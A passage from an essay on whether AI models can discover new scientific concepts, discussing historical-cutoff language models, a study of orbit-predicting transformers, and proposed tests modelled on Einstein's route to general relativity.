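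A second possible case is a proposed theory of quantum gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted on 25 November. It would reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity, and Chandrasekaran developed it over months of close work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If it succeeds, it will be a new theory in the fullest sense. But without a record of who suggested what, readers can't tell how much of the creativity was the model's, just as they can't tell from a paper by two people which of them had the ideas.

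A physical theory, unlike a mathematical one, also has to match nature. Kenneth Chang (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a New York Times article, quotes Marcela Carena of the Perimeter Institute, who points out that a theory can be entirely consistent and still be wrong about nature. The article also reports that current models work well once the terms are fixed. Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli tested AI agents from five companies on 50 unpublished physics problems that would each take an expert about a day. Astra got 49 right. In several cases where its answer differed from the expert's, the expert checked and found the mistake was their own.

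### Problems and definitions that mathematicians took up

A stricter test is whether mathematicians have adopted a problem or definition that an AI proposed. Mathematicians adopted Graffiti's conjectures as problems decades ago, but the concepts in them came from Fajtlowicz. None of the language models' results from 2026 is an equally clear case. Noam Brown said in the summer that Astra was not posing interesting new conjectures.

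Mathematicians have taken up a method from AI. Castelvecchi cites a paper by Alexeev and colleagues on the strategy behind problem 1196, and the simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also built on an AI's discovery. Taking up a method goes further than using a theorem as a fact, because a method can suggest further problems to the people who study it.

The lack of a clear case is weaker evidence than it may seem. Physics World notes that nothing can confirm a new framework the way a checker confirms a proof. A good framework turns up naturally in various branches of mathematics, and other mathematicians build it into their own work. This takes time; Dedekind's concept of an ideal came about 25 years after Kummer's ideal numbers. Even an excellent definition in a manuscript from October 2026 has not had that time.

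AI companies have also aimed at famous questions with definite answers rather than at new concepts. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a correct proof whether it contains a beautiful idea or is full of unreadable calculation. Human researchers seldom form new concepts either. Even new chemicals, a much smaller step, were rare in Foster and colleagues' data.

### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a cleaner experiment at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Such a model can't repeat an answer it has never read. Judges also know which theory to look for, so they don't have to wait 25 years to see whether a concept catches on.

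Testing Zahavy's claim requires a model with a cutoff before the 1907 paper in which Einstein published the equivalence principle. Einstein had his happiest thought that same year. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single four-dimensional geometry by 1908, and in 1911 Einstein published a paper on how gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read all of this. It would still need to form the concept of gravity as the curvature of spacetime, but not to make the jump that Zahavy thinks language models can't make.

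### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried an earlier cutoff. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and tested whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and at special and general relativity.

GPT-1900 received a good deal of help. Zhang reports that Hla described physical effects to it, including the photoelectric effect, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, in which the model had to reason about why its physics failed. It therefore didn't have to notice the anomaly, which for Kuhn is where new questions begin, or decide that it was worth taking seriously.

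The most interesting answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light of the same colour knocks out more electrons, but they come out no faster. Bluer light knocks out faster ones. This is puzzling if light is a continuous wave, because a stronger wave should push harder. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light itself comes in packets with Planck's energy, *hν*, which is larger for bluer light. An electron that absorbs one packet leaves with an energy of at most

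E = hν − W

where *W* is the energy it needs to escape from the metal.

Hla's model suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. That is close to Einstein's packets, but it omits the link between each packet's energy and the light's colour, which explains why blue light produces faster electrons. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles, so the answer could be the beginning of a new concept or a repetition of one already available in old books.

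The model didn't develop the idea, and in most cases it failed outright. According to Zhang, it mostly imitated the style of old texts and had little grasp of how the physical effects were related.

### A model from 1930 that knew about the war

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger historical model with a later cutoff, which they describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, about 12 times as much as Hla's base model had.

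Keeping later knowledge out was difficult, because a library may give a modern book the wrong date, or an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier version of the model could name the president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

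This is a serious flaw in a discovery test. If a model can learn of the United Nations from a stray footnote, a 1911 model could learn of curved spacetime the same way, and its apparent discovery might be repeated from its training data. Modern models used in post-training can also leak later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to judge their model's answers and another to produce practice conversations, and they acknowledge that this makes their model's behaviour less true to its period. A judge trained on modern physics could do more harm in a physics test by rewarding answers that happen to lean towards the right theory.

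Their early experiments test simpler abilities than discovery. In one, the model saw a few examples of Python, a programming language invented about sixty years after its cutoff, and had 100 attempts at each of a set of short programming tasks. It solved a few. In one task, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions. It is a neat transfer to an unfamiliar language, but people were decoding ciphers long before 1930, so the concept was not new to the model.

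They suggest Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers as one future test. It would be an excellent choice because it is Gangloff's clearest example of a new mathematical concept. It would test whether a model trained only on text up to 1930 could arrive at the idea that a clerk's routine can itself be an object of mathematics. General relativity wouldn't work as a test for this model, because its training text could include many books from the 1920s that explain the theory.

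### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

A different experiment avoids old books altogether. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts the motion of planets also discovers the law behind it. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits in the early seventeenth century. Newton later explained them with a single force between any two masses,

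F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where *r* is the distance between the masses and *G* is the same everywhere. The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.
2. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that already worked with something like force should have needed only a few examples to get the rest right. Its forces were poor.
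3. They used software to find the formula that best fitted the forces it predicted. The formulas were nonsensical, and the model used a different one for each slice of the data.

The model had learned to predict without finding Newton's concept. The same team found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on sequences of moves tracked which moves were legal next much more closely than the state of the board that makes them legal. In both cases the model learned what its training rewarded. This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without having the right concept, and it supports Zahavy's point that reducing prediction errors may not be enough.

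This is much weaker evidence that such a model *can't* form the concept. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another because it is so small. Each simulated planet therefore moved in an exact ellipse, and Kepler's rules would have predicted every position perfectly, so learning Newton's law would not have improved the model's predictions. Newton's law becomes more useful where Kepler's rules fail, as in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune because its pull was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Newton also knew about tides, the Moon and falling bodies on Earth, and wanted one law for all of them.

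In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa, the study's first author, explains that the team asked only "have they done it so far?", not whether models are capable of the leap. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, looks for the cause of the failure in the model's inductive biases, the tendencies that determine which patterns it picks up from limited data. Engineers can change these biases. For example, a model that sees a long stretch of an orbit can continue the curve, but one that sees only the planet's last two positions has to work out how its speed and direction will change, which depends on the force acting on it.

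Mullainathan, who took part in the orbit study, also proposes that researchers reward models for how simple their theories are and how much they explain, in addition to how well they predict. The orbit model would have done badly by this standard because it needed many laws where one would do.

### Why small models reveal little about large ones

Hla's model failed, but a small model would almost certainly have failed even if larger ones can form new concepts. Deriving general relativity takes years of difficult mathematics after the first idea, and a model that can barely write one-line programs couldn't do the mathematics even if someone gave it the idea.

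The difference in scale is enormous. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per parameter per token. For Levine and colleagues' model this gives

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²

operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training text, for about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 15 times as many. Nobody expected GPT-3 to discover a theory of gravity, and today's leading models are far larger again.

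The old text is also worse because it was scanned from paper, and scanning software garbles many words. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

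The supply of historical text is also limited. The researchers estimate that they could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. They have also used mainly English text so far, while Einstein, Planck and Minkowski published their main papers in German. A model trained only on English would have to extend a body of work that was mostly missing from its training data.

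A control would make failures easier to interpret. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computing but trained on text from today's web. Researchers could give both models the equivalence principle and ask for its consequences. If the twin couldn't work out that gravity bends light, even after reading about it, the historical model's failure to find general relativity would reflect a general weakness in reasoning.

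Training could also remove some of that weakness without revealing the answer. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and software can generate endless exercises in calculus, geometry and Newtonian mechanics that a student in 1900 would have recognised. A historical model could practise on these for as long as a modern one does. Researchers could then increase the help step by step, from no hints to a list of anomalies to the falling man, and record the least help that leads to the theory. If larger models needed fewer hints, that would be evidence that forming concepts improves with scale. If they still needed the falling man however well they calculated, Zahavy's argument would look much stronger.
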